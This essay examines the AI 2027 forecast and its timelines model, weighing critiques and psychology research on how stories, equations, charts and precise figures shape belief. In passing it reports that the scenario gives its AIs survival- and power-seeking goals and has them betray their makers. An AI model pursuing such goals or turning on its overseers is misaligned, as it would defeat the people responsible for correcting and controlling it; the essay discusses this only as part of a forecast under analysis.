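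He thinks explicit models are better because other people can repeat the calculation, compare it with data and vary the inputs to see which ones matter most. He doesn't see how anyone could do that with a model in someone's head. He accepts that policymakers will still need judgment, and claims only that models can make their judgments "more considered".

The argument has a gap. Turning a hunch into equations reveals some of what the modelers already believed, but it also makes them guess about things on which they had no view. Someone may feel that AGI is probably a decade or two away without having any opinion about how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. The timelines model requires a number for that, so its makers have to come up with one.

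Epstein lists sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model, including explaining how something works, guiding data collection, finding a plausible range of outcomes and educating the public. Plate tectonics, for instance, explains earthquakes but doesn't predict when the next one will strike. Several of these reasons apply to the *AI 2027* models, which can help people see what they disagree about even if every date is wrong. But none of them is a reason to believe a particular date, and the *AI 2027* team does aim for predictive accuracy.

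Pindyck could accept much of this. He calls the early climate models by Nordhaus and others valuable because they helped economists understand how emissions, temperature and output affect one another. He objects when people use the models to choose a policy. He and Epstein mainly differ over how far a model with weak foundations should guide decisions.

### When a bad model may be worse than none

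In forum debates about *AI 2027*, critics answered the defenders with two cases from economics in which they thought a bad formal exercise had been worse than none. The older is Paul Samuelson's forecast of Soviet growth. Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010) reports that the 1961 edition of his textbook put Soviet output at about half of American output but growing faster. Samuelson concluded that the Soviet Union might overtake the United States as early as 1984 or as late as 1997. By simple arithmetic, an economy half the size of another catches up in 24 years if it grows about three percentage points faster, and in 37 years if it grows about two points faster.

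Later editions repeated the analysis but pushed the dates further into the future. By 1980 the forecast was that the Soviet Union would catch up between 2002 and 2012, and Samuelson did not acknowledge that his earlier forecasts had failed. Levy and Peart (2011), in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, found that American textbooks of the period said the Soviet economy was growing faster than the American one, yet kept the ratio of Soviet to American output the same for two decades. Samuelson's 1961 dates implied that Soviet output would rise from 50% of the American figure to between 73% and 89% by 1980. Anyone could have spotted the problem by comparing two editions. But in 2006, 15 years after the Soviet Union ended, Cafe Hayek's *Growing Fast and Getting Nowhere* reported on an earlier paper by David Levy and Sandra Peart and treated the error as a new discovery.

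That is awkward for the defenders, because the numbers were in print and criticism still came far too late to help. The title of Levy and Peart's earlier paper suggests one explanation, that a field becomes fragile when a single model has "monopoly status". Lifland and Kokotajlo are trying to avoid that, and ran a contest to encourage other people to publish scenarios. titotal responded with his own scenario, although he says it isn't a forecast.

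It is less clear that the model itself misled Samuelson. Levy and Peart blame the optimism partly on textbook writers who assumed that the Soviet economy was efficient and left out its institutions. The economist Brad DeLong has argued that the optimism was a reasonable extension of the standard growth model, in which output depends on capital, labour and a term for technology and organisation. *The Solow Model and Soviet Growth Optimism*, by the economist Bryan Caplan on Bet On It, rebuts him point by point. If DeLong is right, a sensible economist could have gone wrong by following the model, which supports the forum critics, whereas if Caplan is right, the textbook writers' own judgment was more to blame. Samuelson might also have been just as impressed by Soviet growth without drawing a graph of it.

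The critics' other case is *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. They reported that rich countries' economies shrank by an average of 0.1% a year when public debt was above 90% of GDP, and politicians in Europe and the United States cited the paper in support of spending cuts. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, and two of his professors examined their working spreadsheet and found that one formula had averaged 15 countries instead of 20. When Herndon and his professors fixed this, included some missing years and weighted the countries differently, average growth came to 2.2%. The formula error accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the change. Most of the rest came from different choices about data and weighting, and Reinhart and Rogoff defended the choices they had made.

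"Growth in a Time of Debt" averaged past data rather than forecasting, and its error is better evidence for publishing the workings than against modelling. For three years, people used its result in policy arguments while the spreadsheet was not public. Herndon found the mistake once he had the file. By contrast, the *AI 2027* team published its code with its forecast, and titotal's critique appeared within three months.

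Whether a flawed model helps depends on how much weight people give it. Suppose a forecaster's own guess about a date is typically off by 6 years, a model's estimate is typically off by 12, and the two errors are unrelated. If she gives the model a fifth of the weight, the typical error of her combined estimate falls to about 5.4 years, so the model helps a little. If she gives it half the weight, the typical error rises to about 6.7 years, which is worse than her guess alone. The benefit also shrinks if the errors are related, as they probably are when the modeller's own hunches supply the parameters.

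So Lifland and Kokotajlo are right about people who know how weak a model is, but the critics may be right about readers who don't. Correcting faults in the April 2025 model, along with a few small changes by the team, lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%, using Lifland's parameters. The law student would have stayed away from law school if she had treated the first figure as her chance of early AGI, but she would have gone if she had used the second. The corrections also moved the model's median to November 2029. Lifland had already adjusted his own median to 2030 by judgment, so the faults misled him much less than they would have misled a reader who simply believed the model.

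The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends the team in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He argues that people can't wait for a better model before making decisions, and that most other claims about the future of AI would fail the same scrutiny much faster. Lifland had called the model the "least bad" one available. Mowshowitz agrees with another commenter that this isn't enough, since the least bad model can still be too poor to use, but he thinks this one is good enough. In the example above, where half the weight goes to the model, the model helps only if its typical error is less than about 1.7 times that of the person's own guess, and nobody knows that ratio for AI forecasts.

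Pindyck allows that a highly imperfect model might be better than none if modellers were honest about its limits, but he thinks they often aren't. The *AI 2027* team did warn on its website that it had set itself "an impossible task", but Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that the timelines supplement had no equally clear warning. They later added one saying that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

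### Short calculations

Pindyck also answers the argument that experts should make their mental models explicit. He says the equations in a climate model are already one expert's opinion, the modeller's. He proposes a short calculation based on probabilities from a panel of experts, which is also explicit and is easier to check, even if some of the experts consult a complicated model first. He expects this calculation to inspire less awe than a large model and considers that an advantage. He developed the idea in a later draft, *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon* (2016).

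The AI Futures Project describes an even shorter calculation about AI. In late 2025, the leading AI companies had revenue of roughly $20 billion a year, growing about 4.1-fold annually. Six more years at that rate would bring revenue to about $95 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, by the end of 2031. Kokotajlo treats this as a rough sign that AGI will come in the early 2030s, not far from the dates he and Lifland get from their much larger model. The weak point is also easy to find. The calculation assumes that growth will continue at the same rate, but every earlier technology industry that grew so fast eventually levelled off. The team gives the calculation some weight but prefers its model, partly because the team wants to predict what might speed up or slow down the trend.

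The team also has good reason to be wary of expert panels. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 2047 for when machines would outperform people at every task, but 2116 for when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The questions differ, but most people would expect the answers to be much closer. Pindyck's method could give a similarly unstable result for AI, however clearly an analyst wrote down the probabilities.

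Lifland and Kokotajlo also argue against keeping the model very simple. If they left out an effect they thought was important, they would have to adjust for it by intuition afterwards, and readers would see less of their reasoning. That is true, but each effect they include needs its own parameters, and they often have to guess those too.

### Assumptions that readers can find and judge

People who call a model transparent may mean that its makers have published the assumptions, or that a reader can find and judge them. Metcalf and Stock combined the two in one of their tests for an official carbon estimate, which required that others be able to replicate the method and nonexperts be able to understand it. Nordhaus published his assumptions by putting the DICE model on his website and explaining it in several books. Pindyck can still call such models black boxes, because a reader may have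 every equation without knowing how to evaluate them.

The timelines supplement had the same problem. One of its two methods began with RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that METR uses to test AI systems. The supplement showed a curve, fitted to past scores, that projected when AI systems would reach the top of the scale. But when titotal read the code, he found that the simulation did not use the curve. It used dates the forecasters had entered themselves. Lifland and Kokotajlo reply that the supplement gave those dates too, though they agree it could have been clearer. titotal had at first claimed that the supplement left them out, and he withdrew the claim after the team corrected him. He had read closely enough to find a bug in the code but had still missed an assumption stated in the text. He had planned to ignore the forecast until a video about it drew millions of views.

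The newer website makes assumptions easier to find, but it can't do much to help readers judge them. One important parameter sets how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. To estimate it, Lifland compared the difficulty of going from one-hour tasks to four-hour tasks, from one week to four weeks, and from one year to four years, without looking at what his answers would imply for the model. Comparing the first two steps gave a figure of about 93%, meaning that each doubling takes 93% as much progress as the one before. Comparing the second and third gave about 70%. He settled on 92%, partly because 70% fitted past data badly. Readers can change that figure in seconds, but to improve on it they would need a good sense of how a four-year software project differs from a one-year project. Lifland doesn't consider even his own estimate strong evidence.

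## The view that the story persuades, with or without a model

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and had a hand in many of the choices behind *AI 2027*, doesn't consider the models an important part of the work, though both its critics and defenders do. In a forum debate about titotal's critique, he called the timelines supplement a "semi-random methodology" that only vaguely informed the story. He compared it to the rough estimate a blogger might include in a post to check that an idea isn't crazy. In his view, people forecasting something this complicated rely on a mental picture that covers far more than a formal model could, and the curve-fitting had shaped the beliefs of almost nobody on the project. He wanted critics to argue with the story, and he wondered whether it would have been better to publish no supplements at all.

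### What the supplements contributed

Habryka wasn't speaking for the team, and Kokotajlo partly disagreed with him. When another participant wrote that the supplements had not generated the story "in any meaningful sense", Kokotajlo called the claim false. He then compared memories with Lifland and went through the supplements one at a time.

The team used the compute figures directly in the scenario, as Lifland also said on the podcast. Early drafts of the AI goals supplement led the team to give the story's AIs instrumentally convergent goals, meaning goals such as survival and power that help with almost any other aim. The security supplement confirmed that a theft of the model's weights was likely and informed decisions about cyberattacks in the plot, but it didn't lead to large changes.

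The takeoff forecast has a more complicated history. The team first used a simplified version of a takeoff model by the researcher Tom Davidson to write a practice scenario, which it mostly scrapped. Later work helped the team choose the milestones and decide how much the AIs would speed up research at each one. Kokotajlo and Lifland couldn't clearly remember how much that work had changed the time between milestones. They mostly used the takeoff model as a sanity check.

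The team used the timelines model in the same way. Kokotajlo had based the original date of 2027, then his median for AGI, on arguments about training AIs to act as agents and on a "very crude, handwavy" early version of the published method that starts from RE-Bench. Before publication, further modelling and new evidence moved his median to 2028. The team kept the story's date, partly to avoid rewriting and partly because an extra year wouldn't have changed the implications. One member guessed that they had put about 5% as much effort into the timelines model as into the scenario.

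The story relies on the supplements for OpenBrain's computing power and for what its AIs want, but much less for its dates. The AI goals supplement compares hypotheses in words, so no simulation supports the plot's most important turn, when the AIs betray their makers. Kokotajlo said Habryka's description was somewhat accurate but undersold the supplements.

Kokotajlo says the team would have rewritten the story if the timelines model had convinced them that 2027 was implausible, but this sanity check was too easy to pass to be very useful. The 80% interval from Lifland's time-horizon model ran from 2025 to 2039, so a story set in 2029 or 2033 would have passed too. Even the corrected model gave about a 30% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

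Readers may have formed their beliefs differently from the writers. The participant whom Kokotajlo corrected had also said that most people outside AI research were extremely surprised to learn that the story hadn't come from the models. If that one person's experience is typical, many readers thought they were reading a model's results in story form, and the supplements gave the story authority even though they had contributed little to its dates. Leaving out the supplements would have avoided that misunderstanding, but titotal would have had no code to check.

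### Why a detailed story seems likely

Psychologists have known for decades that a story can make an event seem more likely, even without a model. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) studied how people judge the probability of a conjunction, which is two or more events occurring together. A conjunction can never be more likely than any one of its events. For example, every year in which a war starts and oil prices rise is also a year in which oil prices rise, so the pair can't be more likely than the price rise.

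They tested professional forecasters at a congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were analysts from industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, even though its prediction required both events. Each forecaster saw only one version and so had no chance to notice the inconsistency.

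Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to the invasion, which supplies a plausible cause for a break in relations. A forecaster asked only about the break may struggle to think of a reason for one. The forecasters also gave a higher probability to a 30% fall in American oil consumption when the question included a dramatic rise in prices, though the gap was smaller, at 0.36% against 0.22%. Tversky and Kahneman suspected it was smaller because people think of a price rise anyway when they imagine such a fall.

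Another of their experiments isolated the effect of the causal link. In one version, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at all. When the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men, the error rate fell to 29%, even though the question still joined two facts with "and".

*AI 2027* gives a cause for nearly everything that happens in it. The superhuman coder speeds up research, which produces better AIs, and the theft of the weights makes the American government more anxious about China. Each added cause can make the outcome feel more likely while making the full story less likely. If a story needs eight independent steps, each with an 80% chance, the chance that all eight happen is about 17%. A reader who finds every step convincing might easily estimate a much higher chance.

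The forum essay *Burdensome Details* advises forecasters to be wary of every "and" and to cut their probability estimates substantially, by a factor of at least four in the Istanbul case. This is a useful habit, but it doesn't work well as a formula because the right cut depends on how closely the events are connected.

### The scenario writers' reply

Scenario writers can answer that the steps in their stories are correlated. If an AI company builds a superhuman coder, it is much more likely to build a superhuman AI researcher soon afterwards. Suppose the first of the eight steps has an 80% chance, and each later step has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The whole sequence then has about a 56% chance, compared with about 17% if the steps were independent and each had an 80% chance.

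Forecasters have gone badly wrong by ignoring how success at one stage changes the odds at later ones. In 2015 Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Even odds at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, but he won the nomination. A candidate who survives the early stages has shown strength that will help him in the later ones, so even odds were probably too low for those.

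Writers also say that one concrete path represents many that lead to the same outcome. OpenBrain could build a superhuman coder without China stealing its weights, or a different company could build one first. If ten paths each have a 5% chance and no two can happen together, the outcome they share has a 50% chance. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one path gives only the chance of that path, which the writers never claimed was high.

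This defends the outcome well but the date less well. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, describes the story as "unrealistically smooth". It links repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step to the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect projects to finish sooner than they do. Wars, tariffs and scandals interrupt real events. Some surprises, such as a hardware breakthrough, would speed up AI, but MIRI expects others to slow it down by more.

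Suppose each of the eight independent steps has an 80% chance of happening on time and otherwise takes six months longer. The most likely single sequence has no delays, but there is an 83% chance of at least one, and the average total delay is almost ten months. A writer who always picks the most likely next step therefore ends up with the earliest possible date. The *AI 2027* team knew that its story was faster than its median forecast, but many readers confused the two.

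Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but "highly misleading" as the main way to estimate probabilities. They also found that people make fewer conjunction errors when they have to think about the parts. In a survey question about heart attacks and age, 65% of students made the error when they estimated percentages. The share fell to 25% when they estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description, and to 11% when they first estimated how many of the men were over 55. By this reasoning, a model that made readers estimate each step of a scenario could make the story less persuasive. The *AI 2027* timelines model doesn't do this for the plot, because it only estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive.

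### Stories compared with statistics

Many experiments, mostly using health messages, have compared how well stories and statistics persuade people. A typical story describes one patient, while the statistical version reports how many people get ill. The results only partly support the view that the story is what persuades people.

Stories can persuade. One meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, found that people exposed to a narrative moved towards its message, with a correlation of 0.17 for beliefs. But on average, stories don't seem to persuade better than statistics. Another meta-analysis, covering 65 comparisons with about 13,000 participants, found practically no overall difference between the two, with a correlation of 0.016, where 0 means no difference.

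The averages may hide a difference in what statistics and stories each influence. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), also a meta-analysis, found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that stories raised people's perception of risk and their intention to act. The effect of statistics on attitudes depended more on the circumstances, and was stronger when the figures were local.

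If this pattern holds for AI, the numbers might have more influence than the story on a reader's estimate of when AGI will arrive, but less on a decision to change careers. The story would then be largely responsible for the life decisions that worried titotal. The comparison is loose because health statistics usually count things that have happened, whereas many of the numbers in the timelines supplement are guesses about the future. Most of these experiments also compared stories with statistics, while *AI 2027* uses both, so they don't show how much more persuasive a model makes a story.

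### Experiments with texts about AI

The closest experiment used a passage from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each one of four readings. Field chose Aschenbrenner's passage as a vivid, emotional scenario of the near future. The others were an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the difficulty of controlling AI, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, and a WIRED article that didn't mention AGI. The experts rated nine statements before and after reading, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about".

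Respondents' answers hardly changed. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no significant effect from any text, and Aschenbrenner's passage and the WIRED article produced similar responses. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text if they were evenly divided, so the survey could have detected only a large effect. Experts with settled views may also be harder to persuade than the general public. Numbers made the argument less credible to at least one respondent, who, when asked what was least plausible in the reading, complained about "OOM-level improvements in X-years" (OOM means order of magnitude) and compared the argument to futurist forecasts based on counting transistors.

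In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, the readers had a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers changed little or not at all, and the results on losing control of AI were inconclusive. Other participants read neutral articles that either did or did not describe AI in human terms, and this wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues suggest that content may matter more than style, which fits the view that people can be persuaded without a display of technical method.

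A date alone seems to do little to alarm people. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey in which researchers told some people that job-threatening AI was imminent and others that it was far off. Those told it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed. If *AI 2027* did alarm its readers, the year in its title probably wasn't enough to do so by itself.

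Stories may work partly by making a risk feel closer. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people work with an AI system to write stories about their own lives under different policies. They ran two experiments, one on science funding and one on satellite cybersecurity, with about 1,900 participants in all. In both, the risks felt closer to people who wrote stories than to people who read an expert's short account, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. This resembles Lifland's remark that a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument, but a risk can feel closer without seeming more probable.

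*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a small forum experiment, did ask participants for probabilities. Some of them read a vignette in which China was about to hand control of its military to an advanced AI, and 38% of those readers authorised an attack to stop it. Reading about conflict may have made people expect more cooperation, though the statistical evidence was weak (p = 0.04). If the result is real, reading a story doesn't always make people think events like those in it are more likely.

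No published experiment seems to have given some readers an AI scenario with its model and others the same scenario without it. Researchers could run one by giving people the *AI 2027* story alone, the story with its charts and timelines supplement, or neither, then asking them how likely a superhuman coder is by a given date. Suppose the story alone raised the average answer by 12 percentage points. If the increase was still 12 with the charts and supplement, Habryka would have good reason to think readers could do without them. If it was 20, the added material would account for the extra 8 points, and the critics would still have to show that the evidence behind it justified a smaller addition.

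## Experiments on whether equations, charts and precise figures raise belief

No experiment has tested a whole scenario, so the best evidence on whether numbers raise belief comes from much shorter texts, such as a research abstract or a paragraph about a drug. The results give critics less support than they might expect. In several experiments, precise figures made a speaker seem more certain. There is one good experiment on equations, and nobody seems to have repeated it. Other researchers failed to replicate the best-known result on charts, and the results on advice from algorithms conflict.

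### Equations

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested whether readers think more highly of research when it includes mathematics that makes no sense. He had moved from pure mathematics to social science in mid-career, and had come to suspect that some social scientists used mathematics to make their papers look impressive.

Eriksson recruited 200 American adults on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. All reported a postgraduate degree and some experience of reading research. Each read two real abstracts from good journals, one about how islanders in the Torres Strait share food and the other about how a criminal record affects job seekers. Eriksson chose one abstract at random and added a final sentence saying that a mathematical model of "sequential effects" had been developed, with an equation. He had adapted the sentence from an unrelated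 paper on reaction times, and the symbols did not correspond to anything in either abstract.

Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. On average, they rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the one without, but the difference depended heavily on what they had studied.

| Field of degree | Raters | Extra points for the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
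| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The average gain was small compared with the variation between people, since the difference between a person's two ratings had a standard deviation of 21 points. Experience of reading research did not reduce the effect, which was at least as strong in people who had read over 100 reports as in those who had read 10 to 100.

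Eriksson presumes that people with little mathematical training find it hard to judge an equation, but he points out that the fields may differ in other ways. With only 69 raters from mathematics, science and technology, he can't rule out a small effect among them. By the usual calculation, their true average effect could be from about −6 to +3.

The sentence he added contained both an equation and a claim that the study had a mathematical model. Raters who skipped the equation might still have thought that a study with a model involved more work, which is a fair guess from the abstract alone. The experiment therefore can't show whether the equation itself impressed people or the mention of a model was enough. If the mention is enough, having a simulation could make a scenario more credible even to readers who never look at the simulation.

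Eriksson also asked about the quality of the research, not whether people believed its findings. A reader might think *AI 2027* is more serious work because of its supplements without changing her estimate of when AGI will arrive.

*Looks like science must be true* (The Jury Expert, 2015), an article by the researcher Aner Tal, describes a related experiment on technical language by Weisberg and colleagues. Participants read short explanations of psychological findings, such as the finding that people overestimate how many others know what they know. The plain version said that this happens because people have trouble switching to another point of view. The other version added that brain scans traced this to circuitry in the frontal lobe, which explained nothing further. Participants rated explanations with irrelevant neuroscience as more convincing, but only when the explanation was poor.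 Eriksson notes that the added neuroscience made neuroscientists no more satisfied with the explanations, and sometimes less.

That fits the critics' worry, because the technical language helped the weakest explanations. The evidence that brain images persuade people is weaker. Lumen Learning's *The Replication Crisis*, a textbook chapter, describes how psychologists in New Zealand tried to repeat a much-cited experiment in which a brain image had made scientific claims more convincing. Their first attempt had 197 participants and found no sign of an effect.

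### Charts

Tal and Wansink (2014), in *Blinded with science*, reported that even a trivial bar chart could make people believe a claim. In their first experiment, 61 participants on Mechanical Turk read a paragraph about a new drug that cut the share of people catching a cold from 87% to 47%. Half also saw a bar chart of the same two percentages. The chart group rated the drug's effectiveness at 6.8 on average on a scale from 1 to 9, against 6.1 for the group that saw only the text. Asked whether the drug would reduce illness at all, 97% of the chart group said yes, compared with 68% of the text-only group. The groups were small, so this large gap reflects only one person who said no with the chart and ten who said no without it.

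In the second experiment, 56 Cornell students gave average ratings of 5.8 with a chart and 4.7 without one. The chart had more effect on students who agreed with the statement "I believe in science", and Tal and Wansink concluded that the chart worked by making the claim look scientific. In a third experiment, 57 shoppers estimated how long a drug's effects would last. Those who saw its chemical formula said about six hours, and the others said about four.

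The second author, Brian Wansink, ran a well-known food research laboratory at Cornell. Journals later retracted more than a dozen of his other papers, and in 2018 the university found that he had committed academic misconduct. His record is a good reason to want results from other researchers, though it doesn't prove anything about the chart experiments.

Such results had already appeared in 2018, when *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts*, by Dragicevic and Jansen, reported four replications with 623 participants in all. Dragicevic and Jansen had expected the effect to appear again and wanted to know what caused it. A chart might make it easier to see how well the drug worked, in which case the extra belief would be at least partly justified. Tal and Wansink had tried to rule this out by asking the students, about half an hour later, to recall the percentage by which the drug reduced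 illness, but people can remember a number without understanding it.

Dragicevic and Jansen's test required some understanding. Participants imagined 20 people who would all catch a cold without the drug, and estimated how many would still catch one with it. If the drug cuts the rate from 87% to 47%, about 54% of those people will still get ill, so the best answer is 11.

| Replication | Participants | Effect of the chart on belief in the drug | Average error on the test of understanding, compared with text alone |
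|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123, international | No increase | 35% lower |
| 2 | 164, international | No increase | 9% lower |
| 3 | 176, international | No increase | 22% lower |
| 4 | 160, United States | Decrease | 3% lower |

In the first replication, 87% of people who saw the chart thought the drug worked, compared with 90% of those who saw only the text. Only the 35% reduction in error was unlikely to be due to chance. Dragicevic and Jansen pooled the four experiments and found that the chart had probably improved understanding slightly and had very likely made people a little less convinced.

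The replication researchers couldn't explain why their results differed so much from the original ones. The largest discrepancy was among people who saw no chart. Their average belief in the drug was 6.5 in the second replication, but only 4.7 among the Cornell students in the original study. The original gap may therefore have been due more to an unusually doubtful comparison group than to the chart.

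Dragicevic and Jansen then wrote to some American participants whose answers looked odd, but only three from the chart group replied. Two thought that the reduction in illness was too small to call the drug effective, and that a small sample or uncontrolled variables might explain it. One bar was labelled "Control", which Dragicevic and Jansen suggest may have reminded people that the figures came from a trial they could question. Defenders of explicit models hope that charts will prompt this kind of questioning, but three replies are far too few to show that they do.

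In the fourth replication, the chart was no more persuasive to people with a stronger belief in science, contrary to what Tal and Wansink had found. But relative to the text, the chart did worse among people who doubted that a drug company could prevent colds at all than among neutral people. That matches an earlier study of real social issues, in which charts were more persuasive than tables for neutral and sympathetic readers, but less persuasive for opponents. Charts about AI may likewise have more effect on undecided readers than on sceptics.

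The drug chart was plain and accurate, so these findings don't show that every chart is harmless. Other research has found that distorted charts mislead people, and even an honest choice of what to plot can matter. In a reply to Tal's article, someone who makes graphics for trials redrew the drug chart to show people who stayed healthy instead of people who fell ill. That share rises from 13% to 53%, so the designer could describe the same result as people being "300% healthier" instead of "40% less sick".

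Dragicevic and Jansen mainly advise measuring understanding whenever one measures persuasion, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a chart has misled people or helped them. This would be harder with *AI 2027*. The drug chart showed exactly the numbers readers needed, but the timelines supplement to *AI 2027* included a fitted curve that its simulation did not use, so a reader could have understood the curve and still misunderstood the model.

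### Precise numbers

The evidence is better for precise figures. Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer published two experiments in 2014. In the first, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, volunteers saw other people's supposed answers to geography questions, some in whole numbers (21 miles) and others to two decimal places (20.85 miles). The volunteers judged that people who gave more digits were more confident.

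The Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science* describes a second experiment that copied the television game *The Price Is Right*. Players received price suggestions from an audience and then picked audience members to help them with later prices. They were more likely to pick people who had given precise suggestions, such as $63, than people who had given round ones, such as $60.

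Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, measured how the precision of an estimate changes the range of outcomes people expect. They gave 90 students an announcement about a construction project and a calendar with the planned completion date marked. The students circled the earliest and latest dates on which they thought the work might finish. These dates were an average of 140 days apart when the announcement gave the project's length as "1 year", 105 days apart when it said "12 months", and 84 days apart when it said "52 weeks".

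Another 267 people imagined that a garage had told them how long a complicated car repair would take. Those who heard "1 month" expected the best and worst cases to be about 25 days apart, while those who heard "30 days" or "31 days" expected a gap of about 20 days.

Zhang and Schwarz explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. Listeners assume that a cooperative speaker is only as precise as her knowledge allows. A friend who says she will arrive in two hours might reasonably take two and a half, but a friend who says 115 minutes implies that she can estimate her arrival more closely. This assumption is usually sensible, because people tend to speak more precisely when they are more confident, but it can mislead listeners when a speaker has another reason for being precise.

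The writer of a month-by-month story has another reason to be precise, since every event needs a month. In *AI 2027* the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 because the plot needs a date, while the range from Lifland's time-horizon model ran from 2025 to 2039. A reader who applies the ordinary rules of conversation will imagine a much narrower range, even if no author meant to suggest one. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it is the most direct way the findings on precision could apply to the scenario.

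Readers may also prefer narrow answers. In an older experiment that Zhang and Schwarz cite, 80% of participants preferred an estimate of $18–20 billion to one of $20–40 billion, although the true value was $22.5 billion and only the wider estimate contained it. If people treat forecasts the same way, they will find a single year more useful than a fourteen-year interval that is more likely to contain the truth.

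Precision can also change how far people move away from a number. In *The power of precise numbers* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2013), 112 participants on Mechanical Turk estimated what a shop pays for a DVD drive that it sells to customers. Their guesses averaged $8.20 below the shop's price when that price was $30, but only $4.70 below it when the price was $29.75. The difference was large, at about four-fifths of a standard deviation, though each average comes from fewer than 30 people.

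A second pair of experiments tested whether irrelevant precision affects people's estimates. Participants learned that the basketball player LeBron James, who ranked fifth in the league for shooting accuracy, made either 50% or 50.2% of his shots. Those who saw 50.2% estimated that the eighth-ranked player made 47.3% of his shots, while those who saw 50% estimated 41.0%. The extra decimal made no reliable difference to estimates for the 108th-ranked player.

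But the number still affected students' estimates. When another 70 students estimated the accuracy of the 108th player, they said about 33% if they knew James's figure and 42% if they didn't. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. Part of it was reasonable here, because if the fifth player on the list makes half his shots, the 108th must make well under half. Similarly, "2027" may influence readers' own estimates, even when it is presented as a rough date. To find out how much of that influence is unearned, researchers would have to compare the date's effect with that of an equally prominent date backed by less evidence.

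The experiments give fairly firm evidence that more precise figures make a speaker seem more confident and better informed. The evidence that precision changes what people believe is weaker, because the samples were small and the same two researchers ran several of the studies.

### When precision backfires

Zhang and Schwarz found in their 2012 experiments that finer units made participants more confident in an estimate only if they trusted the speaker's knowledge and honesty. A reader who thinks that nobody can forecast AI should therefore gain little extra confidence from a forecast given in months rather than years.

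Precision can also become a disadvantage when it reduces trust. In a 2016 paper in *Psychological Science*, David Loschelder and colleagues reported five experiments on opening offers in negotiations over property, jewellery, cars and pay. More precise offers had more influence on amateurs' replies. With experts, precision helped up to a point and then began to hurt, because they took excessive precision as a sign of incompetence. This did not happen when the person making the offer gave reasons that made him look competent.

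That exception could apply to the supplements. An AI researcher might find a date like March 2027 absurdly exact if it came with no explanation, but be more patient with it after seeing a long technical document beside it, whether or not the document's contents justified the month. This is speculative, since the finding concerns negotiations rather than forecasts, but a supplement could influence expert readers even if it doesn't impress them directly.

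In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that tempt them to give a quick wrong answer. Low scorers thought a highly confident forecaster was more expert, but high scorers tended to see great confidence as a sign of incompetence unless something about the situation suggested that certainty was possible. The experiments covered financial advice, product performance and sports results.

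Palmeira and Heath also found that forecasters could look more expert by varying their confidence from one prediction to the next, even if their average confidence fell. The *AI 2027* team did something similar when it warned that its forecast was much less grounded after 2026. That warning might have increased the team's credibility with reflective readers. The added credibility would be unearned only if those readers came to trust the later dates more than the warning justified.

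In InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, Oppenheimer cited psychological research on legal settings which found that people become more sceptical of someone whose confident statement turns out to be wrong. He added that nobody had tested this for investments. For AI scenarios, this scepticism would come late, because a reader who in 2025 trusts a precise date has to wait years to see whether it was right.

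### Advice from computers and algorithms

A model might also gain authority because people think a computer is neutral or knows more than they do. The DVD experiment offers a small test of this. Some participants chose three retailers and saw a message that a program was calculating the average price. The program then gave the same $29.75 or $30 that other participants had received from a shop. This time precision made no difference. People guessed that the shop's cost was $8.10 below the precise price and $7.60 below the round one.

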